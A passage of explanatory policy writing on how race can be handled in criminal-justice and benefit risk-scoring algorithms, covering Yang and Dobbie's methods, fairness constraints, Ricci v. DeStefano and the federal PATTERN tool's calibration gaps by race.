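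Yang and Dobbie call the two-step method "colorblinding inputs." They also propose "minorities as whites," in which the analyst fits the model using only white defendants and then applies the resulting weights to everyone. Race cannot distort the weights because everyone in the data used to fit the model is white.

They prefer white defendants as the baseline because of policing. If officers arrest Black men more readily than white men, a prior arrest is weaker evidence of a Black man's conduct than of a white man's, and a later arrest is a worse measure of whether he reoffended. Weights learned from white defendants avoid both problems, provided that the white defendants' records are accurate. But the agency still applies those weights to Black defendants' records, including any arrests that a white man would not have faced for the same conduct.

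In the worked example, a model fitted on group B alone gives 0.20 in zip 1 and 0.10 in zip 2. Those scores are exactly right for group B and 0.20 too low for every member of group A. Yang and Dobbie also give an invented example, in which 40 of 50 Black defendants miss court but a model fitted only on white defendants predicts about 27. An agency that used such scores with a fixed cut-off, or reported them to judges as probabilities, would knowingly be using numbers that did not match its own records.

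A weight can also change sign. Among all defendants in New York, a property charge lowered the predicted risk by 1.3 points, but among white defendants alone it raised the risk by 2.6 points. A Black man accused of theft could therefore get a higher risk score from the white-only model, even though the method was designed to protect him. That may be why the white-only model released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the race-blind model at the 70% level. The white-only model did better when the outcome was rearrest before trial instead of a missed court date. At the 50% level, Black men then made up 68.0% of those released, compared with 66.0% under the race-blind model.

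Yang and Dobbie suggest that an agency concerned about sex could fit its model on white women, or on white men, and apply it to everyone. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* warns that using men as the baseline would overstate women's risk. The same statistical procedure can treat Black defendants as white or women as men. The first makes sense to the extent that the measured difference comes from policing, but the second makes little sense because much of the measured difference is probably real. Before it picks a baseline, an agency has to decide how much of the difference is real, which it cannot determine from the regression.

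### Three scores for federal offenders

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, used the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment to compare ways of handling race when predicting arrest for a violent crime. Their matched sample had 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. One version of the algorithm left race out, another tried to blind the algorithm to race's effects, and another had access to race.

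All the versions predicted about equally well. When one person who was arrested for violence and one who was not were picked at random, the arrested person had the higher score 71% or 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between score and race varied much more, from 0.00 to 0.21.

Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that giving the algorithm access to race can most improve calibration and the balance of error rates between groups, though agencies cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. In the worked example too, only the model with race gives each group the right score. But that model is also the hardest to defend under the Constitution. Matching probably also made the Black and white samples more alike than the two groups are in the full federal caseload, so an agency that ran the same comparison on everyone under supervision might find larger differences.

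In both the New York and federal results, leaving race out or removing its proxy effects changed which people the model got wrong but changed overall accuracy very little. An agency therefore cannot easily justify one version over another by saying that public safety required it.

### When software chooses the predictors

The two-step method relies on a stable weight for race. The legal scholar Talia Gillis tested this with a lasso, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. The lasso kept race in some random samples and discarded it in others, and when it kept race, the weight varied. The proxy effect an agency removed would therefore depend on which sample it drew. Gillis concluded that regulators should stop trying to police a model's inputs.

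Yang and Dobbie answer that the analyst can clean each predictor before the software sees it, by subtracting the part that race predicts. The software then has no race column to keep or discard. This solves the problem of stability, but it seems to bring race back into the scoring. In the worked example, 80% of group A live in zip 1, so a resident of zip 1 from group A gets a cleaned value of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A resident from group B, of whom only 20% live there, gets 0.80. With the correct weight of 0.10 and an overall average of 0.25, the scores are

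group A: 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.27

group B: 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.33

Two people from the same zip code now have different scores because of their race, and the agency has to know each person's race to calculate them. Courts would almost certainly treat that as a racial classification. The groups' average scores also become equal, which was not a goal of the original two-step method. The agency could avoid this by cleaning only the training data and scoring people on their raw records, but with complex software nobody can be sure that the proxy effects would cancel out. The white-only method avoids this problem because the software never has a race column and needs no cleaned inputs.

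### Is fitting with race a use of race?

Yang and Dobbie argue that both of their methods satisfy the Equal Protection Clause. Their argument under the color-blind reading is that either method gives two people with the same record the same score. A race-blind model does too, but its weight on zip code is b + cd, where c is the weight of race, so race still influences the score. Fitting the model with race lets the analyst remove that influence. Yang and Dobbie add that the anti-subordination reading also supports their methods, since the purpose is to keep past discrimination from raising Black defendants' scores.

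They also argue that the fitting step should not trigger strict scrutiny. Courts have let the census ask about race, and let police use race to search for a suspect when a witness has described the suspect's race. A legislature may be conscious of race when it draws an election map, so long as race does not override its other aims. In their view, a model that uses race only to set the weights on other facts is no more suspect than these practices.

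The objection is that setting the weights is part of deciding who goes free. Prince and Schwarcz list models of this kind among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but they write that the process "explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group" in order to prevent the effects of discrimination. The worked example partly supports them. Because the agency used race, everyone in zip 1 scores 0.06 lower than under the race-blind model and everyone in zip 2 scores 0.06 higher. A person from zip 2 whose score rises above the cut-off as a result could say they were denied release because of race, though the same would have happened to a neighbor of the other race.

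Some of these comparisons are weak, since the census confers no benefit or burden and a witness's description concerns one person. The argument from election maps has weakened the most, because the Supreme Court said in *Callais* that the more lenient test applies only to districting. Yang and Dobbie also wrote three years before the Harvard decision.

Their equal-treatment argument holds up better. Harvard's system could produce different results for two applicants who differed only in race, whereas under the two-step method, changing only a defendant's race would not change the score. But the agency would still have relied on racial data to arrive at that score. The precedents on race-aware design, which concern much more than this one step, do not clearly say which of these facts a judge should put first.

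Yang and Dobbie knew of no agency that used either of their methods, but they describe something close in a footnote. In a 2016 report on a planned sentencing tool, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission wrote that race and county both predicted reoffending and that neither was in its risk scale. The commission had still controlled for both when it estimated the effects of the other factors. It presented these controls as routine statistical practice in a note explaining why the scale did not include race.

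## When group data are used to correct a model

An agency can use group data to correct a model in several ways. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission fitted its model with race and then scored people without it. An agency can also change the training records, the predicted outcome, the instructions to the software or the choice of model, or use a separate scale or cut-off for each group. Xiang (2022) notes that most such techniques use protected characteristics or proxies for them, which puts them in tension with discrimination law. The tension grows as race plays a more direct part in the decision about a particular person.

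For example, a hypothetical unemployment office has files on 1,000 past claims from people with the same record. Of the 900 white claimants, 270 (30%) exhausted their benefits, and of the 100 Black claimants, 50 (50%) did. A race-blind model gives them all a score of 32%, because 320 of the 1,000 exhausted their benefits. The office sends a letter about job-search help to anyone who scores at least 35%, so none of them gets the letter.

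| Correction | Black claimant's score | White claimant's score | Who gets a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% | Neither |
| Count each Black claimant's record nine times | 40% | 40% | Both |
| Predict a different outcome | 36% | 36% | Both |
| Give each group its own scale | 50% | 30% | The Black claimant |
| Lower the cut-off for Black claimants to 30% | 32% | 32% | The Black claimant |

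### Better records or a better outcome

Counting each Black claimant's record nine times is a simple form of reweighting, which gives a small group more influence in fitting the model. The file now holds 1,800 claims, of which 720 ended in exhaustion, so everyone scores 40%. The race-blind score was 2 points too high for white claimants and 18 points too low for Black claimants, an average error of 3.6 points. Reweighting makes the error the same size for both groups here, but raises the average to 10 points.

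Removing faulty records does not have this drawback. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim gives the example of software that chooses which restaurants a city should inspect. If the software relies on customers' complaints and online reviews, it sends inspectors to Asian restaurants too often, because the reviews reflect stereotypes about cleanliness. A city that drops the reviews has paid attention to race, but it still scores every restaurant by the same rule. Kim thinks such corrections raise no legal problem, since nobody has a right to an advantage that comes from biased data. The city could also justify the change without mentioning race, because the reviews are poor evidence of dirty kitchens.

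Kim would also allow an agency to oversample a minority group, because the finished formula does not use race to score anyone. That conclusion is less certain, because nothing is wrong with the old claims in the unemployment office's files and the office picked the number nine to give one racial group more weight. Banks and colleagues list retraining on reweighted data among the corrections that courts might now consider discriminatory.

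The office might instead find that it has been predicting the wrong outcome. Some claimants lose their benefits for missing an appointment and stay out of work, but the records count them as people who did not exhaust their benefits. Suppose this happened to 30 of the white claimants and 10 of the Black claimants. If the office predicts long unemployment instead of exhaustion, the total rises to 360 of 1,000, and everyone with this record scores 36%.

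Kim considers changing the outcome a model predicts clearly lawful, because it doesn't involve deciding anything about anyone based on race. Her main example is a health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It predicted how much patients would cost. Black patients use less care for the same level of need, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting chronic illness instead worked about as well and greatly reduced the gap. Even a judge who distrusts race-conscious design would find it hard to object to basing a health score on illness. An agency that tried ten outcomes and kept the one with the smallest racial gap would have a weaker case, unless it could also explain why that outcome was the right one to predict.

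### Fairness constraints

Software normally chooses the weights that make prediction error as small as possible. A fairness constraint changes this goal. In one common form, the software minimizes

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The gap might be the difference between the average scores of Black and white claimants. If λ is 0, the result is the ordinary model. Raising λ makes the gap smaller but increases the model's error. The software needs race data to measure the gap during training, but the finished formula does not use race as an input.

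Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job applicants to see how such formulas affect individuals. The men averaged about 11 years of experience and the women about 5. The employer had hired on experience alone, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. The software also had data on hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but differs between men and women. When the software had to narrow the hiring gap, it counted long hair in an applicant's favor. Some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired were rejected, and some long-haired men were hired instead.

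*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, describes a similar effect in admissions. The constraint was meant to help women, and it favored applicants in fields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction. But it penalized applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including the women who applied to them.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that a formula without a race column can never be more accurate than separate cut-offs for each race, if both select the same number of people from each group. If an office wants to give ten more places to Black claimants and ten fewer to white claimants, it loses the least accuracy by adding the ten highest-scoring Black claimants below the cut-off and dropping the ten lowest-scoring white claimants above it. A formula without race has to raise the scores of everyone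 with some trait that is more common among Black claimants, so it selects some white claimants who have the trait and passes over some Black claimants who lack it.

The formula can match the separate cut-offs if the other predictors reveal everyone's race. If some function g turns a person's record x into their race z, the analyst can rewrite any rule f(x, z) as f(x, g(x)). The new rule has no race column but treats every person as the old one did. Lipton and colleagues think it should be no less legally suspect. Exact reconstruction is unlikely in practice, but a constraint gives designers a reason to add predictors that reveal race and do little to predict the outcome.

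Kim answers that these are reasons to doubt whether constraints are good policy, not whether they are lawful, and she calls their legal status quite uncertain. In her view, changes to a model are easier to defend in law if designers can give a substantive reason for each one, such as unreliable data, than if the software simply adjusts the model until the groups' results match. A constraint on the gap in selection rates is hard to defend by that standard, because it makes a racial proportion part of the agency's goal.

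### Choosing among finished models

An agency can also compare finished models and pick the one with the smallest racial gap. The city that scores applicants for bus driver jobs, for example, could choose a version without zip code. Some applicants would get an interview under one version but not the other.

Kim argues that a rejected white applicant will struggle to show that he would have been chosen if the designers had ignored race. She cites experiments in which removing one person's record from the training data changed other people's results surprisingly often, as did drawing a different random sample. Designers make many choices like these, so there is no single correct model to compare against.

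Her argument is stronger when designers consider race early in a project than when they consider it at the end. If they considered race while making dozens of small choices, nobody can reconstruct the model they would otherwise have built. But if an agency finishes a model, looks at its results by race and switches to another, the rejected model is the obvious comparison. The bus-driver applicants could run both versions and list everyone who lost an interview because of the switch.

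### A separate scale or cut-off for each group

Recalibrating the unemployment office's score by group makes it correct for both groups, at 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for Black claimants instead would send letters to the same people as recalibrating, so a court would probably treat the two methods alike. The same would probably be true if the groups were men and women.

Few lawyers defend separate cut-offs. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, compare them to the 20 points that made Michigan's admissions formula unlawful in *Gratz*. Kim points out that the 1991 ban on within-group scoring and separate cut-offs applies to employment tests, and that a score calculated from résumés might not count as a test. An employer that used either method on such scores would still be subject to Title VII's general rule against disparate treatment. Public agencies seldom openly adjust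 scores by race, though Oregon built a fairness correction into a child welfare tool.

The law professor Deborah Hellman also rejects separate cut-offs, but in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) she defends a different use of race. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A race-blind tool must give housing the same weight for both groups, which overstates the risk of Black defendants with unstable housing. Hellman would let the tool use race to determine whether housing counts. She argues that this is not, or not clearly, disparate treatment. In Kim's summary of her reasoning, the government may use generalizations that refer to race, as police do when they follow a witness's description, but not generalizations about a racial group.

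Hellman's own example is hard to place on the safe side of that line, since "housing matters less for Black defendants" sounds like a generalization about a racial group. Her rule would also allow a tool to count a trait against Black defendants and ignore it in everyone else, if the trait predicted reoffending only among Black defendants. Hellman aims to make predictions for each group as accurate as possible, but in the Harvard case the Supreme Court did not accept even well-meant uses of race that changed individual results.

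Kim found some support for recalibration in a footnote to Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). Powell wrote that if a university used race only to cure "established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance," then "it might be argued that there is no 'preference' at all." That is close to the situation of the office that gives its Black claimants 50%, but the footnote is tentative, and Kim says most people have overlooked it.

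A deeper difficulty is deciding who counts as alike. Nguyen and colleagues trace the principle that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike" to a 1920 Supreme Court decision. The two claimants have similar records but different risks. Recalibration gives the same treatment to people with equal risk, and a race-blind score gives it to people with equal records. When the difference in risk comes only from race, the Court's recent decisions favor comparing records.

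### What happened in New Haven

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. To avoid favoring white candidates by accident, the firm oversampled minority firefighters when it studied what the jobs involved, and it put two minority members on each three-person panel that graded the oral exam. The city's rules let it consider only the top scorers for each vacancy.

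| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed it | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed it | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion to captain | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The city's civil service board held five meetings on whether to accept the results. Frank Ricci, a firefighter with dyslexia, said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and paid a neighbor to read the books onto tape. Other firefighters said the questions had little to do with New Haven. Each side threatened to sue. The board split two to two, so the city discarded the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued the city.

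The city said it had feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The lower courts accepted this, and the trial judge added that the city had treated everyone alike because nobody got promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results only because the higher scorers were white, and that this was a decision based on race regardless of its aim. Title VII allowed such a decision only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable.

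The racial gap was large enough to start a disparate-impact case, but Kennedy held that a gap alone was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. It had not asked its consultants for their report on the exams' validity. Its main evidence of an alternative was a telephone interview with a rival consultant, who had not studied the exams in detail and whom the city later hired.

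Kennedy rejected the rule each side proposed. The firefighters argued that an employer should be allowed to act only if it was in fact violating the disparate-impact rules, but he thought this would nearly halt voluntary compliance. The city argued that good faith should be enough, but he thought this would lead to quotas in practice. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have required only good cause.

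Kennedy's treatment of the city's proposed alternatives matters most for risk models, because one of them was much like changing the weights in a risk score. The written exam counted for 60% and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy found no evidence that the new weights were equally valid, and wrote that changing them could well have violated the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. He wrote that rounding scores after seeing the results, so that more candidates would tie, would have violated it.

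### Does it matter when the agency makes the change?

Kennedy distinguished designing a test from throwing out its results. He wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. He did not object to the consultants' oversampling, and praised the city for being "careful to ensure broad racial participation" at that stage.

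Kim reads *Ricci* as a case about people who had relied on a promise, and Ho and Xiang also think it may not prevent an agency from improving an algorithm, even one already in use. Unemployment claimants do not study for a risk score as the firefighters in *Ricci* studied for their exam, and future claimants have no right to be scored by last year's formula. On this reading, an agency may replace a model for racial reasons as long as it does not take back results people have already earned.

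That reading is plausible, but the opinion does not fully support it. Kennedy wrote that the injury arose "in part" from the firefighters' expectations, which implies that some of the injury came from the use of race. He also discussed expectations only after concluding that the city had made a racial decision.

Comparing two models falls somewhere between designing a test and discarding its results. New Haven's consultants could not know who would pass when they designed the test. An analyst who tries two models on last year's applicants sees who wins and loses by race, as the city's board did, but those applicants lose nothing by the comparison. That difference should matter under Title VII, because permission to design a fair test would be of little use if the designer could not check whether the design worked.

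Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that timing solves the problem. In a separate opinion he imagined an employer that avoids a quota but designs its hiring to produce the same numbers. "Intentional discrimination is still occurring, just one step up the chain," he wrote. The Justice Department took much the same view in its 2026 opinion on Title VII. But an agency that removes a misleading predictor, unlike Scalia's employer, is not aiming at a fixed racial result.

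An agency can reduce the risk by comparing models before it scores anyone and applying a new version only to later applicants. A state that analyzed by race the letters it had already sent, and then rescored the same claimants, would be much closer to New Haven's position in *Ricci*. The case is only a partial guide for parole boards and benefit offices, because the Court decided it under Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

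### Is a correction affirmative action?

Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most corrections as affirmative action, and so to apply strict scrutiny. They doubt the usual defenses. Designers may say that race is only one of many inputs, but so did the University of Michigan's admissions formula, which the Supreme Court struck down, have many inputs. If designers use race only in training, they may lose accuracy, which makes it harder to show that the method is narrowly tailored. And if they use a stand-in for race, such as a person's name, a judge may still treat the method as a use of race.

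One proposal borrows from *Croson* and the other cases on government contracts, which allow explicit racial numbers to remedy documented discrimination. Suppose the University of Michigan could show that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. A 20-point adjustment would then offset that disadvantage. An agency could correct its risk scores for its own past discrimination in the same way. The measured disadvantage would also set the size of the correction, which designers usually have to guess.

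Ho and Xiang concede that the method would leave many biases uncorrected. For example, an agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data would struggle to show that it was responsible for the company's past hiring. They suggest that *Croson* may help, because the Court said in that case that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in private discrimination. Kim adds that few agencies will gather proof of their own discrimination, since doing so would invite lawsuits. Legal room for the method has also shrunk since 2020, as the 2024 ruling against the Minority Business Development Agency showed.

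Kim thinks Ho and Xiang should first ask whether a correction discriminates at all, since being aware of race is not the same as classifying people by it. Texas, for example, guaranteed university places to the top 10% of each high school because legislators wanted more Black and Hispanic students, and the Supreme Court seemed untroubled by that law. Scalia himself wrote in *Croson* that a state could undo past discrimination by giving preference to small or new businesses. On this view, an agency would need special justification for a quota or a separate cut-off, but not for fixing its data or its outcome.

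In 2022 Kim predicted that the Harvard decision would probably be limited to higher education. Banks and colleagues were much less hopeful in September 2026. They imagine an employer who finds a racial gap and either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. Both steps "could be viewed" as discrimination under the reasoning of *Ricci*. They write that, by the logic of *Callais*, only an effort to counter intentional discrimination would justify taking race into account. They don't endorse this possible direction of the law, and they note that courts could read *Ricci* more narrowly.

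Their fear is well founded for corrections that aim at a racial result. The map in *Callais* was drawn to give Black voters a second majority, which is more like setting a separate cut-off for each race than finding a better measure of illness. The fear is less convincing for errors that an agency could justify fixing without mentioning race. An agency that gives up accuracy to narrow a gap between groups falls between these cases and is the most likely to end up in court.

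No court appears to have ruled on any of these corrections in a public risk model, so it is undecided whether using race only in training is a racial classification, and whether recalibrating a score for accuracy is a preference. *Ricci* allows an employer to make a racial decision when it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows a public employer to do so.

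### What corrections cost in accuracy

The best evidence from public programs suggests that a correction can reduce accuracy very little. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs in areas such as education, mental health and housing safety that could not help everyone in need. They left the model unchanged and adjusted how many people the program selected from each group, so that it reached a similar share of the people in need in every group. The disparities shrank and accuracy barely changed. They concluded that the trade-off "can in fact be negligible in practice."

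This is probably because people near a cut-off have similar risks. If an office replaces ten people who score 35% with ten who score 33%, it can expect to lose 0.2 correct choices. The loss per replacement grows as the office goes further down the list, so closing a large gap reduces accuracy more than closing a small one. Banks and colleagues cite other research, including a 2017 paper by Sam Corbett-Davies and others, that found fairness constraints do reduce accuracy. A result about allocating help may also not hold for detention decisions, where mistakes are more serious.

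The same three researchers later tested several methods on four policy problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). Separate cut-offs consistently removed disparities, while the results of many other methods varied from problem to problem. This fits the proof by Lipton and colleagues that no race-blind formula can do better for the same number of places. But Ho and Xiang, Hellman and Kim all expect courts to reject separate cut-offs, and an agency that uses legally safer corrections cannot assume they will work as well.

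Ho and Xiang see this as an argument for using race, because a narrowly tailored policy should not needlessly give up accuracy or fairness, as race-blind models often do. The current Supreme Court is unlikely to accept that argument. It also would not help a rejected job applicant who proposed separate cut-offs by race as a fairer and equally effective alternative. Kennedy held in *Ricci* that an employer cannot be blamed for refusing a method that breaks the ban on adjusting scores by race.

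## How agencies check a tool for group disparities

Before an agency can correct a model, someone has to find out how its errors differ between groups. The Federal Bureau of Prisons can check this directly because it records each prisoner's race. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers about race, so researchers who studied its audits estimated race from names and addresses.

### How a prison score affects release

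The First Step Act of 2018 lets many federal prisoners earn time credits that move them out of prison earlier. It also required the Justice Department to create a tool that predicts who will reoffend and to validate it every year. If the validation finds unwarranted disparities between groups, the department must reduce them "to the greatest extent possible." The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has been in use since 2020.

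PATTERN adds up points for 15 items, including age, criminal history and misconduct in prison. The total places a person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. The scoring guide is in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). For example, a 40-year-old man might have 10 criminal history points (a federal count based on past sentences), a high school degree, no drug problem, and no record of violence, escape or misconduct. He gets 21 points for his age and 32 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for his degree and 6 for having no drug problem. His total of 45 puts him at medium risk, which starts at 40 for men. When he turns 41, his score drops by 7 points and he becomes low-risk. Finishing two or three prison courses would take off 6 points, which would make him low-risk sooner.

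The move from 40 points to 39 can increase the credits a prisoner earns and make them easier to use. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row earn 15. The higher rate adds up to about 180 days a year instead of 120. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit, prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau applies any of their credits.

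PATTERN scores men and women on separate scales, since a shared scale would overstate women's risk. Each sex has a general scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending, and a prisoner has to be at minimum or low risk on both to earn the extra credits. The points also differ by sex. For example, completing residential drug treatment takes 4 points off a man's general score and 6 off a woman's. The separate scales seem to work. Among people released in the year to September 2019, 47% of men and 31% of women reoffended, but among those at low risk the rates were 31% for men and 34% for women.

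None of the scales uses race. According to the National Institute of Justice, the designers also removed two items after public comment because people thought the items worsened racial disparities.

### What the reviews found

Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, review PATTERN for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. Their August 2024 review used the records of 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, before the Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN. They calculated the score each person would have had and checked whether that person reoffended within three years. They counted a new arrest, except for most traffic offenses, or a return to federal prison as reoffending.

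PATTERN ranks people fairly well. If one man who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the man who reoffended has the higher general score 77.5% of the time. The figure for women is almost the same. By race and ethnicity, the figure is 86% for Asian men, 80% for white men, 77% for Hispanic men, 75% for Black men and 73% for Native American men.

Those percentages show how well the tool ranks people within a group. They do not show whether a risk level means the same thing in every group. The counts published by the National Institute of Justice show that it does not:

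| General risk level | White men who reoffended | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

A Native American man at low risk was about as likely to reoffend as a Black man at medium risk, yet the Black man would earn fewer credits and need the warden's approval to use them. (The 12% for Native American men at minimum risk comes from only 34 people.)

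Hester and Labrecque also compared reoffending among people with the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The pattern for women was similar. Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely. The score overstated the risk for Black men and women by more than in the previous year's review, while the overstatement for Hispanic men had shrunk from about 6 points.

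The violent scale errs in the other direction, since Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same violent score to be rearrested for violence. Correcting the general scale would therefore help Black men, while correcting the violent scale would hurt them. Both scales affect who gets the extra credits, since 7.0% of all men missed the lower risk levels only because of their general score and 4.5% only because of their violent score.

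These comparisons all rely on arrests. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the general scale overstates their risk by more than 6.6 points. The same bias could explain part of the 4.9-point gap on the violent scale, because that scale counts weapons arrests and police often choose whom to search. Nobody can settle this with the Bureau's present data.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

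Most public argument about risk tools concerns a different measure, how often a tool labels harmless people dangerous. If a medium or high risk rating counts as a prediction of reoffending, PATTERN wrongly flagged 19% of white men and 41% of Black men among those who did not reoffend. Among those who did, it missed 37% of white men and 23% of Black men.

Part of this gap would exist even if every score were accurate. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 60% and 20%, and both are accurate for everyone. The prison flags the people who score 60%.

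| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score 60% | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Score 20% | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Harmless people whom the tool flags | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool misses | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, but a harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group B. To close the gap, the prison would have to treat some people in Group A with a 60% risk as safe, or some people in Group B with a 20% risk as dangerous.

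Alexandra Chouldechova set out the arithmetic in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate, V the share of flagged people who reoffend and M the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool correctly flags p(1 − M) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − V)/V wrong ones, and those fall on the 1 − p who are harmless. The false positive rate is therefore

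p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

If two groups have the same V and the same M but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about average scores rather than flags. In the invented case, the scores of reoffenders average 50% in Group A and 40% in Group B, and the scores of people who don't reoffend average 33% and 26%. A calibrated score can make both averages equal across the groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

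The formula also shows how much of PATTERN's gap in false positive rates can be explained by base rates. Half of the Black men reoffended, compared with 43% of the white men. If PATTERN had performed for Black men as it did for white men, with 72% of its flags correct and 37% of reoffenders missed, the false positive rate for Black men would have been about 25%. That is 6 points above the rate for white men, but the actual gap was 22 points. PATTERN's flags were right less often for Black men, and it flagged 59% of them, compared with 38% of white men. Some of that difference in flagging would remain even with perfect calibration, because the group with the higher base rate would still be flagged more often, as in the invented case.

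The National Institute of Justice quotes researchers who think that unequal false positive rates are often better evidence of differences between the groups than of bias in the tool. Its reviewers focus on whether the same score means the same risk for each group. That is reasonable, but PATTERN falls short on that measure too, so the proofs that a tool generally cannot satisfy both measures do not excuse its results.

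The same arithmetic produces different error rates for men and women. The general scale misses 64% of the women who reoffend but only 30% of the men, and it wrongly flags 11% of the women who don't reoffend and 29% of the men. A man could call that unfair, even though men and women labeled low-risk reoffend at nearly the same rate.

### How the designers responded

The yearly reviews have found mistakes that nobody was looking for. The first, in January 2021, found errors in how the developers had coded and scored some items, and the department rebuilt the tool. The current version dates from 2022. Racial differences in prediction were about the same before and after the rebuild.

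In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on the general scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) lists three aims for the change: giving more people the chance to earn credits, reducing racial and ethnic disparities, and protecting public safety. The change narrowed the gaps in who qualified for every group except Hispanic women, whose gap with white women stayed the same. Because everyone kept the same points, it did not affect the risk that a given score represented. A Black man with 38 points was still a lower risk than a white man with 38, but both now counted as low-risk.

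The department has not given each racial group its own scale, as PATTERN does for each sex. Doing so would fix the problem directly, but it very likely would not survive strict scrutiny. The department has instead looked for a better outcome to predict. At meetings in September 2022, outside groups urged it to count convictions instead of arrests and to give old offenses less weight. A year later, the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data about new convictions. Convictions require more evidence than arrests, so they should depend less on an officer's discretion. But prosecutors can convict only people police have arrested, so part of any bias in policing would remain.

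The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that nobody can settle whether PATTERN is fair until the department addresses errors in the tool, its definition of recidivism and its choice of inputs. The objection has some merit, because a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still misstate the risk of crime.

### Since August 2024

The August 2024 review of PATTERN appears to be the latest. In January 2026, GAO still described it as the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reports, *AG Reports on FSA*, includes no newer one. GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the department could use conviction data. It also noted that a separate requirement to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and recommended that Congress consider extending it.

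The missing review would have been the most informative so far. It was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group that included prisoners whose scores could have affected their release dates. All earlier reviews tested PATTERN on people who had not been scored with it in prison. The pandemic and the protests of 2020 would have made the results harder to interpret, because both probably changed whom police arrested.

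The Federal Bureau of Prisons still relies on PATTERN. Under its policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), issued in May, staff rescore prisoners at their regular program reviews. In September the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee time credits and compliance with the First Step Act. The announcement does not mention PATTERN or racial disparities.

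### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS audits about one individual tax return in 200. Software often selects the returns, and race is not an input. Nobody could check the results by race until January 2021, when President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity. In response, Treasury Department economists worked with a Stanford team and gave it anonymized data, according to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for AI research.

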